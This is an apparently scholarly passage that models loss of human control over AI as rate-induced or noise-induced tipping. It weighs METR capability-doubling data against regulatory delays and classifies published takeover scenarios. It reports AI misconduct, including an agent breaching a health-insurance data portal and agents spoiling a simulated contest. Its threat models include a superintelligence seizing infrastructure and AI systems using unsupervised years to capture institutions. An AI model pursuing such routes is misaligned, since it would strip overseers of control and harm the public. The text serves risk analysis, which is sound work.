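In the cubic equation used earlier to find a threshold, the boundary never rises above 0.58, so a state that starts at 1 is always above it. Pressure that stops short of the threshold therefore cannot tip the system, however suddenly it arrives. The same is true of Battu's model of adaptive capacity when AI assistance rises to any level below 0.58. To make the usual diagram of a fold show rate-induced tipping, Ritchie and colleagues had to tilt it so that the equilibrium moved far enough for the boundary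 to pass the equilibrium's old position.

In these simple models, AI that only weakens an existing form of oversight therefore does not cause rate-induced tipping. For that to happen, the safe arrangement itself has to move, so that last year's safe arrangement now lies in the basin of attraction that leads to loss of control.

The plant–herbivore model that O'Keeffe and Wieczorek analyse shows how that can happen. Faster plant growth supports more herbivores in the long run, but herbivores eat less where plants are overgrown, because tall plants are poorer food and may hide predators. Suppose the plants' growth rate rises from 0.75 to 1.35 per day. If the middle four-fifths of that rise takes about 22 days, the herbivores multiply fast enough to keep the plants short. If it takes 11 days, the plants become overgrown before the herbivores have multiplied enough. The herbivores then eat less,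 which lets the plants grow further, and the herbivores die out even though plants are abundant. Code review could fail in the same way if reviewers skim when the queue is long and the faults they miss create more changes to check.

Ritchie and colleagues define a critical rate by keeping the shape and size of a change fixed and varying only its pace, so each critical rate applies to a particular path. In their tilted example, a larger change has a lower critical rate. A critical rate found for one scenario therefore cannot be assumed to hold in another where AI advances further or in sudden steps.

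An analyst can test a written scenario by taking an institution as it is at the start, placing it without warning in the world of a later chapter, and assuming that AI stops advancing there. If the institution would struggle but eventually catch up, whatever point in the story it was moved to, the speed of change probably did not end human control. If it would fail, but an institution that had developed alongside the technology would cope, then rate-induced tipping is possible. The analyst still has to show that change in the story is fast enough to cause it.

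The check is weaker when the system's state has several parts. Wieczorek, Xie and Ashwin (2021), in *Rate-Induced Tipping*, explain that such a system may approach its equilibrium by a roundabout path, and a moving boundary can overtake it on the way. Basin instability still shows that some change is fast enough to tip the system, but a system without it may also tip. For example, a regulator might respond to a new technology by moving staff out of an older field, and so be more exposed halfway through the transition than before or after it.

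Much of the theory also assumes that the forcing eventually levels off. Hastings and colleagues say ecologists need new methods for forcings that do not, such as a continuing rise in global temperature. The same problem arises if we assume that AI will keep advancing without a plateau.

### When there is only one place to settle

A search for basin instability also misses reversible tipping in systems with a single equilibrium, because these systems have no second basin. Wieczorek and colleagues call such a system excitable if its threshold separates a direct return to the equilibrium from a long detour back to it.

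Ashwin and colleagues give an example with a fast variable x₁ and a slow one x₂:

ε dx₁/dt = x₂ + λ + x₁(x₁ − 1)

dx₂/dt = −(x₁ + x₁² + x₁³ + x₁⁴ + x₁⁵)

The small number ε makes x₁ react quickly. The sum u = x₂ + λ can be thought of as accumulated strain. Again, λ rises at rate r, which adds strain at that rate, while the slow variable x₂ removes it at a rate that depends on x₁. The fast variable x₁ comes to rest where u = x₁(1 − x₁). The right side has a maximum of 0.25, at x₁ = 0.5, so x₁ can come to rest only while u is at or below 0.25.

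At x₁ = 0.5 the slow variable removes strain at a rate of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32, or about 0.97. If r is lower than that, strain stops building up before x₁ reaches 0.5. If r is higher, u passes 0.25 and x₁ rises sharply. With ε = 0.01, x₁ exceeds 10, more than twenty times its highest resting value. Strain is then removed very quickly, so u drops and the system swings back. If λ is still rising too fast, the cycle repeats.

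In a hypothetical AI version, x₁ would be the rate of serious incidents, u the number of unfixed weaknesses, and λ the spread of new AI agents. While agents spread slowly, each incident prompts repairs and few weaknesses remain. If agents spread too fast, incidents overwhelm the people making repairs, and each incident makes the next more likely. Eventually the damage is so great that everyone drops other work to deal with it, and oversight recovers.

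Such behaviour is useful in the nervous system. Wieczorek and colleagues mention a class of nerves that tolerate a high voltage if it builds up slowly but fire if it rises quickly. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) uses the term "excitably fragile" for systems in which this behaviour leads to failure. O'Sullivan, Mulchrone and Wieczorek (2022), in *Rate-Induced Tipping to Metastable Zombie Fires*, propose that fast warming can push peat soil into a hot underground state, which would explain fires that vanish in autumn, smoulder through the winter and reappear in spring. Their model has no sharp boundary between a mild response and an extreme one, so nobody could identify the exact moment when the soil tipped.

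"Reversible" means only that the equations eventually lead back to the earlier state. In *When very slow is too fast*, the prey population recovers after its collapse, but its density first falls to about 10⁻¹², at which a real population would have no animals left. If the model includes some noise, the prey may die out, followed by the predators.

Human control could fail to return for a similar reason. A model might show oversight dropping almost to zero and then recovering, whereas in reality the last people who knew how to run it would have retired or lost their authority. The excursion could also change things the model leaves out. If AI systems, or the people who command them, used a few unsupervised years to take over the institutions that would have restored control, the old equilibrium would no longer exist for the state to return to. Even if control did return, any deaths in the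 meantime would be permanent.

An analyst who finds only one equilibrium should also ask how far the system moves away from it before returning, how long that takes, and whether anything essential would be lost in the meantime.

### Power grids and penalty shoot-outs

The clearest example from a human system is the electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment. Ritchie and colleagues use a simplified model with two generators and one group of consumers. The model has one normal state and can leave it in two ways. In a blackout, the voltage falls to zero and stays there. In the milder case, the voltage drops for a while and then slowly recovers, which is an excursion of the kind just described.

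When demand rises slowly enough, the model grid always keeps up. Ritchie and colleagues then raised demand to the same peak at three higher speeds. The peak was below the critical level, so the grid could have supplied it indefinitely, but all three runs ended in a blackout.

They repeated the runs with demand falling back as fast as it had risen. The slowest of these pulses still caused a blackout, the middle one caused a temporary drop in voltage, and the fastest caused no noticeable disruption because it was over before the grid could react. This shows that faster change is not always more harmful. A fast reversal helped here, but in some systems it can itself cause tipping, which makes countermeasures harder to choose.

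Ritchie and colleagues connect the model with the 1990 football World Cup semi-final between England and West Germany (which they mistakenly place at Euro 1990). The operators of the national grid had prepared for a surge in demand after the match, but had not allowed for extra time and penalties. When the match finally ended, demand rose so quickly that they had too little time to react, and England narrowly avoided a blackout. On this account, the grid could have met the peak if demand had risen more slowly.

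Ritchie and colleagues say only that this was "arguably" the result of rate-induced effects. They do not model the evening, and their source is a magazine article about energy storage. Because the grid held, nobody can check whether it was close to a basin boundary or merely under strain. The episode does show that a plan can anticipate the level of a demand but misjudge its timing. A government could make the same mistake with AI if it prepared for a certain capability but expected years between the first signs and widespread use.

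Evidence from slower human institutions is harder to interpret. *Rate-induced tipping in a solvable model with the Allee effect* (Yoshioka, 2026) applies the idea to Japan's inland fishing cooperatives, whose membership rose from about 215,000 in 1963 to 567,000 in 1983 and fell back to 213,000 by 2023. In the model, a cooperative movement needs a minimum membership to remain attractive, and that minimum rises over time. It overtakes the actual membership in late 1983, and the model predicts that the last members will leave in 2051. The equation's exact solution shows that whether membership dies out depends on the accumulated pressure, not on any single year's value.

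The model fits the data well, but it has seven adjustable parameters and was fitted to only twelve observations. In the best fit, the minimum eventually rises to within one member of the largest membership the model allows, about 1.59 million, which leaves almost no margin, as would happen near a bifurcation. A slower rise would have given the cooperatives more time, but they would still have been vulnerable. The case is stronger evidence that a rate-induced model can describe an institution's decline than that speed caused this one.

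### From the equations to AI

Each quantity has a plausible counterpart in human control over AI, but some of the counterparts are guesses.

| Quantity | In AI terms | What is assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing λ | AI capability, or how widely people deploy it | That one measure captures what overseers have to cope with |
| Equilibrium | The oversight that institutions would settle into if AI stopped changing | That they would settle, and that people would then be in control |
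| Speed v | How fast that settled arrangement shifts as AI advances | That each advance calls for a known amount of adaptation |
| Recovery rate k | How fast institutions close a shortfall by hiring, training or passing laws | That the rate stays constant as the shortfall grows |
| Margin R | The largest shortfall from which they would still catch up | That there is such a limit |

The forcing is the easiest of these to observe, though capability alone may be the wrong measure of it. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions. The next section covers measured speeds of AI progress and institutional response.

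The boldest assumption is that AI oversight has an equilibrium, meaning a level towards which society is moving. That level is easy to confuse with the level society needs. The software firm has an equilibrium because its managers hire whenever capacity falls short. If no legislature or company responded to a shortfall in AI oversight, the gap would widen at any speed of progress, and slowing AI down would only delay the outcome. Rate-induced tipping requires institutions that would catch up if they had time. A historical case in which regulators eventually mastered a new technology would support that assumption, but it would not show how large a shortfall they could have survived.

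The recovery rate could change in either direction. If AI tools helped the firm's reviewers learn twice as fast, k would double to 4 and the critical speed would rise from 600 to 1,200 extra changes a year. If the extra changes left experienced reviewers too busy to train newcomers, k would fall, and so would the critical speed. AI progress could have both effects at once, so a critical speed calculated from last year's response times might be too low or too high.

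The remaining element, the margin, depends on a feedback, as it did for the capability-control gap. At the firm, the limit of 300 exists because overworked reviewers quit. Without a comparable feedback, evidence that AI is outpacing its overseers supports only the weaker claim that oversight will be late and the delay will harm people.

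## Measuring how fast AI changes and how fast institutions adjust

Applying the rate test to a whole society requires three estimates: how fast AI changes, how fast institutions close a gap, and how large a gap they can survive. Researchers have measured how fast AI changes many times, though they disagree about the unit. The dates of laws and incident reports give a rough idea of how fast institutions respond, but nobody has measured how large a gap they can survive.

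### Doublings of what?

The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

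METR first estimated in March 2025 that the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only 130.8 days, or 4.3 months, since 2023. The older tasks had given 165.3 days since 2023, so the estimated recent growth rate rose by about a quarter.

The doubling time is more reliable than METR's time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rate test needs only the doubling time, which stays the same if every horizon is wrong by the same factor. The doubling time could still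 be biased if METR hired stronger people to time the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. This possibility has not been tested.

However, two doublings of the time horizon need not represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

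The measure also fails for the strongest systems. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on work that takes judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

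AI companies' internal figures are lower than benchmark-based estimates. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, according to data OpenAI published on its own research in November 2026. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such internal figures with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. For the length of task that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the benchmark estimate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

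A 33-fold difference is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would trail the benchmarks by less than two years but improve at the same speed. Naam argues the difference is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies. If so, the rate test should use a lower speed for real work. However, four months at one company is a short record, and Anthropic has published nothing as detailed.

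Measuring AI by its inputs gives a higher speed. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that effective training compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing power, grows more than tenfold a year. Including improvements made after the main training raises this to more than thirtyfold, or nearly five doublings a year, compared with 2.8 for the time horizon since 2023. Both figures can be right because a doubling of compute is a smaller step than a doubling of the horizon. An analyst can use either measure as long as the margin is in the same unit. Comparing the growth of compute with a margin in time-horizon doublings, for example, would make institutions look slower than they are.

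### From proposal to enforceable rule

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. The Act's first bans applied in February 2025, nearly four years later. At one doubling every seven months, AI advanced by about 6.5 doublings in that time.

The EU's measured response time depends on the start date chosen. The original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT, and legislators added them during the negotiations. The obligations for such models applied from August 2025, 32 months, or about 4.6 doublings, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The Act as adopted gave the Commission no power to fine the developers of these models until August 2026.

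California was quicker. SB 53, its law on the most advanced AI models, was introduced in January 2025 and took effect about a year later, in January 2026. But it followed a stricter bill that the governor had vetoed in 2024, so the legislature had already done much of the work. The process took almost two years if measured from the introduction of the vetoed bill.

SB 53 also requires developers to report the most serious incidents within 15 days of discovering them. It does not limit how long discovery takes, which can be much longer than 15 days. In the Hugging Face case, discovery took about ten weeks.

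These dates give delays, but the model requires a recovery rate, k. Converting a law's date into a rate means guessing how much the law achieved, since a law that takes four years may close most of the gap or hardly any of it. A company can close part of the gap within days, as OpenAI did when it stopped its test runs. To estimate k properly, researchers would have to measure the same shortfall repeatedly after a single change in AI. For instance, they could track the share of planted faults that reviewers catch in the months after a new coding agent arrives.

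### An example with made-up institutions

As an illustration, suppose institutions would halve their gap with AI in three years if AI stopped advancing, and that they can survive a gap of up to 1.5 capability doublings. Then k = (ln 2)/3, or 0.23 a year, and the critical speed kR, derived in the previous section, is 0.35 doublings a year, or one doubling every 2.9 years.

If capability instead doubles every seven months, it grows by 1.71 doublings a year. The shortfall rises towards v/k, about 7.4 doublings, which is five times the margin. It exceeds the margin after about a year if institutions start with no shortfall, and after about four months if they start one doubling behind.

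The table shows the shortfall, in doublings, at which institutions would eventually level off for other speeds.

| Time to halve the gap | AI doubles every 4.3 months | AI doubles every 7 months | AI doubles every 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 year | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 years | 12 | 7.4 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 40 | 25 | 4.8 |

Institutions keep up in none of the twelve cases with a margin of 0.1, in four with 1.5, in eight with 5, and in all twelve with 50. The measured doubling times since 2019 differ by a factor of less than two, and the time to halve the gap is probably between months and a decade. There is no such range for the margin, so someone could choose one that gives any of these results.

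A small difference in the margin can matter. If institutions halve their gap in three years and AI doubles every seven months, a margin of 5 lasts nearly five years, a margin of 7 lasts about twelve years, and a margin of 8 is never exceeded.

Recent history provides a weak check. Suppose institutions had no shortfall at the start of 2023, close half of any gap in three years, and have faced a doubling of AI's time horizon every 4.3 months since. By December 2026 they would be about seven doublings behind, yet people have not visibly lost control of AI in general. The margin may be larger than seven doublings, institutions may adjust faster than the example assumes, or each doubling of the time horizon may require much less than one doubling's worth of new oversight. The worst possibility is that the state has already crossed the boundary and is moving away too slowly for anyone to have noticed.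 The record is consistent with all four explanations, but it is evidence against treating the result of combining a margin of 1.5 doublings with slow institutions as a forecast.

The linear model is also too optimistic if overloaded institutions slow down, because the critical speed is then lower than kR.

### Late, or past recovery?

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it only in September, about three months later. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a November 2026 article in Information Age, reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The government was planning stricter rules about two months after it learned of the breach. It found out within one doubling time of AI capability, but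 any reform will have taken longer than that.

This case shows a lag but no tipping. The delay did not make the next notification less likely, and if AI had stopped advancing in June, the government would still have found out and responded. It would be more worrying if incidents began to leave more weaknesses unfixed and those weaknesses led to more incidents, as in the previous section's example. One case cannot show whether that is happening.

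A second lag concerns arXiv, the website where scientists post papers before peer review. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called a stopgap in response to AI. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, as Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*.

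The cap may have done more than that headline suggests. October has one more day than September, so submissions per day rose by only about 1 per cent, whereas doubling in two years means growth of about 3 per cent a month. One month is too short to tell a slowdown from chance. Even if the cap failed, that would show that arXiv had chosen a weak remedy, since the cap limits how much each person can submit but not how many people submit. Tipping would require a feedback, such as overworked volunteer moderators quitting and leaving more work for the rest. The figures contain no sign of such a feedback, and arXiv can still tighten the cap.

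In the remaining case, the response came too late to matter. Google DeepMind simulated a mathematics conference at which AI agents spoiled the contest before humans had read the complaints. That contest could not be saved, but the organisers can restart the simulation, so humans did not lose control in any wider sense. It is also unclear whether speed was the cause. If the agents would have spoiled the contest just as badly at a slower pace, with people reading every complaint on time, the problem was the rules. Researchers can test this in a simulation by slowing the agents down and leaving everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a health service or a preprint server.

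### Will AI progress speed up?

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort now grows by less than 5 per cent a year, but they estimate that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They therefore argue that once AI contributes about as much to research as people do, total research effort will start to grow at nearly AI's rate.

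They imagine history since 1925 running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. They compare this to everyone being awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, because speeding up technology has the same effect as slowing down everything else. In the linear model, likewise, multiplying v by ten produces the same shortfall as dividing k by ten.

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's investigators spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attribute about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators found most informative. Lorica notes in *AI Is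 Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the investigators analysed the benchmarks, and that it fell to 1.4 when they included models from other companies.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, changed its forecasts within days, mainly because of this assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect that AI will probably replace even the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4 per cent even in the most aggressive version of their model.

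Such a surprise can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. If the true acceleration is 1.4 and AI accounts for 80 per cent of it, AI's contribution is a factor of only about 1.3. Several of the group's other methods also point to 2027 or 2028, but most extend recent trends, and one relies on employees' own reports of how much AI helps them.

The group's record gives some reason for caution. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had reached about 65 per cent of the pace in their AI 2027 scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75 per cent. They had overestimated the speed, but three-quarters of that pace is still very fast. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would correspond to fully automated coding, or whether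 any finite one would.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask the narrower question of whether progress would keep accelerating if researchers received no extra staff or computing power. In their basic model, two feedbacks affect the discovery of better algorithms. Past discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. The strength of each feedback is an elasticity, the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient. Progress accelerates by itself if the two elasticities add up to more than 1. If they were 0.5 and 0.3, for example, growth would gradually slow without more staff or computers, but it would speed up if the second rose to 0.6.

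They calculate that crossing the threshold requires one more point on a broad index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 per cent and rising, but it dates from September, before METR's assessment. Progress can also be fast below the threshold, because companies keep adding computers and people.

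A one-off doubling of AI's speed of change often doesn't alter the result of the rate test. If institutions halve their gap in three years, and AI goes from one doubling every seven months to one every three and a half, the eventual shortfall rises from 7.4 to 14.8 doublings. This acceleration changes the outcome only if the institutions' margin is between those values. Institutions with a smaller margin would have failed anyway, and those with a larger one still cope.

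If AI keeps accelerating, no fixed margin is large enough. Suppose AI now doubles every 4.3 months and institutions start with no shortfall. A margin of 20 would last forever if that speed stayed constant, but less than three years if the speed itself doubled every year.

### Capability in the laboratory and effects outside it

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also expect AI capabilities to improve quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly and that this will limit how fast AI transforms society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

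If they are right, the forcing in the model should be AI in use rather than AI in the laboratory. Suppose capability doubles every 4.3 months in the laboratory, but slow adoption means that capability in use doubles only every three years. Institutions that halve their gap in three years would then level off 1.4 doublings behind capability in use, just inside a margin of 1.5. If the forcing were laboratory capability, the same institutions would level off 12 doublings behind.

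An organisation's slowness helps only when it delays adoption of AI more than oversight. The habits that delay a hospital's use of AI may also delay its supervision of AI, and if inertia halves both v and k, the shortfall is unchanged. Medicine may be a case where slowness helps, since a regulator can refuse to approve a drug until its trials are complete.

The argument is weakest where AI can do harm before anyone has adopted it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still under test, so slow adoption by customers could not delay the harm. Automated research inside an AI company is similar because the developer is also the first user. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about hospitals and courts while the AI Futures Project is right about AI laboratories. The relevant speed for testing a scenario is the one that applies where people in that scenario lose control.

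### Can AI speed up institutions too?

Institutions can also use AI, which might raise k. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose building AI tools for negotiation, forecasting and advice before they become urgent, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use in government. They still expect human brains and institutional schedules to limit the speed of good decisions. As an example, they note that the United States Food and Drug Administration met to discuss a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Faster data analysis would not have shortened that notice period.

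When AI speeds up only some steps of rule-making, the other steps soon take up most of the time. Suppose a new rule takes 36 months, 12 for research and drafting and 24 for consultation, negotiation and votes. If AI makes research and drafting ten times faster, the rule still takes about 25 months. If the time institutions need to halve the gap falls in proportion, from 3 years to 2.1, those with a margin of 1.5 can keep up with one doubling every 2.0 years instead of every 2.9. To keep up with a doubling every seven months, they would have to halve the gap in just over seven months.

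Legislators could also shorten the remaining steps, but some of those steps exist so that people can object. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi say that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. Even if a government could keep pace with AI by removing people from its decisions, it would give up some of the control it was trying to protect.

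Technical oversight has fewer fixed delays. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) presents automated AI researchers as potential safety researchers too and sets a target of March 2028 for building one. If these researchers improved oversight as fast as they improved AI, k would rise along with v. So far AI seems to help more with work that speeds up AI, such as coding, where a computer can check the answer. Designing tests of AI is oversight work, and METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful.

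Even substantial help may come too late. In the earlier example, the institutions have a margin of 1.5 and AI doubles every seven months. Suppose each doubling also makes the institutions 20 per cent faster at closing their gap. They would be fast enough to follow AI at that speed after about five years, but their shortfall would have passed the margin after about one year.

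## Classifying published scenarios, including those that mix routes

Published scenarios rarely give a margin or a recovery rate, so readers cannot calculate which route they follow. They can still sort a scenario by asking what would have had to be different for people to stay in control:

1. Does the good equilibrium survive at the final level of forcing, and at every level on the way there? If not, the scenario follows bifurcation tipping.
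2. If it survives, would slower change have avoided the outcome? If so, the tipping is rate-induced.
3. If slower change would not have helped, did it take a shock? If so, the tipping is noise-induced.

If it did not take a shock either, society must have started outside the basin of the good equilibrium, or the story contradicts itself.

The question about the equilibrium comes first because the other answers matter less if the equilibrium does not persist. According to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025), if no unbroken branch of stable equilibria connects the start to the end, a system tips however slowly the forcing changes. Shocks and the speed of the forcing then affect when the system collapses, but only reversing the forcing in time can prevent the collapse.

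Some scenarios combine routes. An analyst can check whether a scenario does by changing one factor at a time. If people would have kept control without the shock, and would also have kept it despite the shock had AI advanced more slowly, then both the shock and the speed of AI progress contributed.

The labels "gradual" and "sudden" don't reliably indicate which route a scenario follows. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as an accumulation of disruptions that weakens society until a critical event triggers a catastrophe. That definition describes erosion followed by a shock, but the paper's flow chart has no triggering event. It leads from capable AI through mass unemployment to people who cannot afford basic necessities, which could be either bifurcation tipping or a steady decline.

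### Kasirzadeh's decisive and accumulative hypotheses

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Under the decisive hypothesis, a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale catastrophe. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

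Kasirzadeh compares the decisive and accumulative cases using systems analysis, which traces how a disturbance starts, spreads through connected systems, grows and transforms the whole system. In the decisive case, the disturbance has one source. For example, a superintelligence told to make paperclips takes over computers, then factories and power grids. Each gain makes the next one easier, and nothing counteracts the process. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disturb part of the economy, politics or the military. These disturbances amplify one another, and society becomes less able to correct itself.

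The route that fits the decisive hypothesis depends on why the superintelligence has the wrong goals. If every superintelligence would escape control, no good equilibrium exists once one is built, and the route is bifurcation tipping, however sudden the takeover looks. If wrong goals are a rare mistake, the takeover is a shock, and the route is noise-induced tipping. In an early warning that Kasirzadeh quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote only that "we might make a mistake".

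Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040. Fake content has made rational public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent control more than 70 per cent of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down unstable financial markets and cause riots, and people who no longer trust one another cannot restore order. AI failures spread to hospitals and communications, and regional conflicts grow into wider wars.

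Kasirzadeh's definition requires a trigger for the collapse, so this society would have survived longer without the attack. The collapse is therefore noise-induced tipping after a long erosion. However, the attack grows out of years of worsening cybercrime, so it is not an independent accident. The same developments that shrink the margin also make the shocks larger. The speed of automation also contributes, because it leaves workers too little time to retrain. Slower automation might have left a margin large enough to survive the attack.

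One objection is that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but societies recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. The scenario explains in detail how society collapses, but not why it could never recover.

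### How erosion makes a modest shock fatal

In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, compares accumulative risk to a banking system. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash. As long as they could borrow from one another, the system absorbed shocks, so individual failures did not lead to stricter rules. Once reserves were low enough, the kind of shock the system had previously survived could bring it down.

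The cubic equation dx/dt = x − x³ − p shows how much erosion can add to the danger from shocks. In the table, the random disturbances stay at strength σ = 0.3 and only the pressure p changes.

| Pressure p | Height of the hill | Mean wait | Chance of tipping within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1,150 years | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 160 years | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | roughly 36 years | roughly 24% |

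A pressure of 0.2 is about halfway to the threshold of 0.385. The equilibrium level of control has fallen only from 1 to 0.88, but the wait is about 30 times shorter. The escape-time formula is rough in the last row because the hill is low compared with the disturbances.

Control would last indefinitely at p = 0.2 if there were no noise. Without erosion, the chance of losing it within ten years would be under 1 per cent, and only about one in every 24 institutions that tip at p = 0.2 would still have tipped.

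Erosion also allows a smaller single shock to cause loss of control. With no pressure, a shock of 0.8 moves x from 1 to 0.2, still above the basin boundary at 0, so control recovers. At p = 0.2, the same shock moves x from 0.88 to 0.08, which is below the boundary because it has risen to 0.21, so control is lost.

Investigators of such a collapse would easily find the shock but could overlook the erosion. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* repeats safety engineer Nancy Leveson's warning against preventing only the event that triggered a failure. The weaknesses exposed by that event would remain when the next one occurred.

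Shocks can also slow erosion. In *The enrichment paradox*, AI failures slowed it by forcing people to keep practising. An analyst therefore cannot assume that removing every disturbance from a scenario makes it safer.

### Apollo's vulnerable society

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research describe erosion followed by a shock specifically for AI. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", which they compare to a bomb that needs only a spark. In this state, an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and access to cause loss of control. People might grant that access under competitive pressure, or the system might gain it by exploiting security flaws.

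The shock in this scenario is a malfunction, which can be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its developers did not intend, or an ordinary fault. The paper's example of a fault is a rare string of characters that made early GPT models explain an unrelated word. The paper describes loss of control as implausible without a malfunction. The good equilibrium therefore survives until a shock comes, and the route is noise-induced tipping after erosion.

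Stix and colleagues call every deployment in this state a "roll of the dice" and conclude that society would almost certainly lose control eventually. This holds if the danger per deployment stays above some minimum. If each deployment carries a 1 per cent risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 63 per cent after 100 deployments and 95 per cent after 300. But if developers learned enough to halve the risk with each deployment, starting from 1 per cent, the total would never exceed 2 per cent. Stix and colleagues are right that no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults, but their conclusion depends on how quickly the danger falls rather than on whether it reaches zero.

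The term "suspended" loss of control refers to the period before disaster strikes, and it covers two situations that may look equally calm. In one, safeguards hold a dangerous system in check, so society is still inside the basin and stays there unless something goes wrong. In the other, an AI system is already accumulating resources and will cause disaster unless society intervenes. Society has then crossed the basin boundary and must act to return.

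The classification also assumes that vulnerability stops increasing. If companies kept giving AI more access every year, the good equilibrium might disappear, and a malfunction would then determine only when control was lost.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues describe how control could be lost without a jump in AI capability or a plot by AI systems. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because these systems need human work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need staff and customers with wages. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears.

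Competition drives the change. Firms that insist on close human oversight lose to those that don't, and governments face the same pressure from rival states. The systems also weaken one another's defences. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can spend the money lobbying against limits on AI. If the state instead supports the unemployed, citizens come to rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

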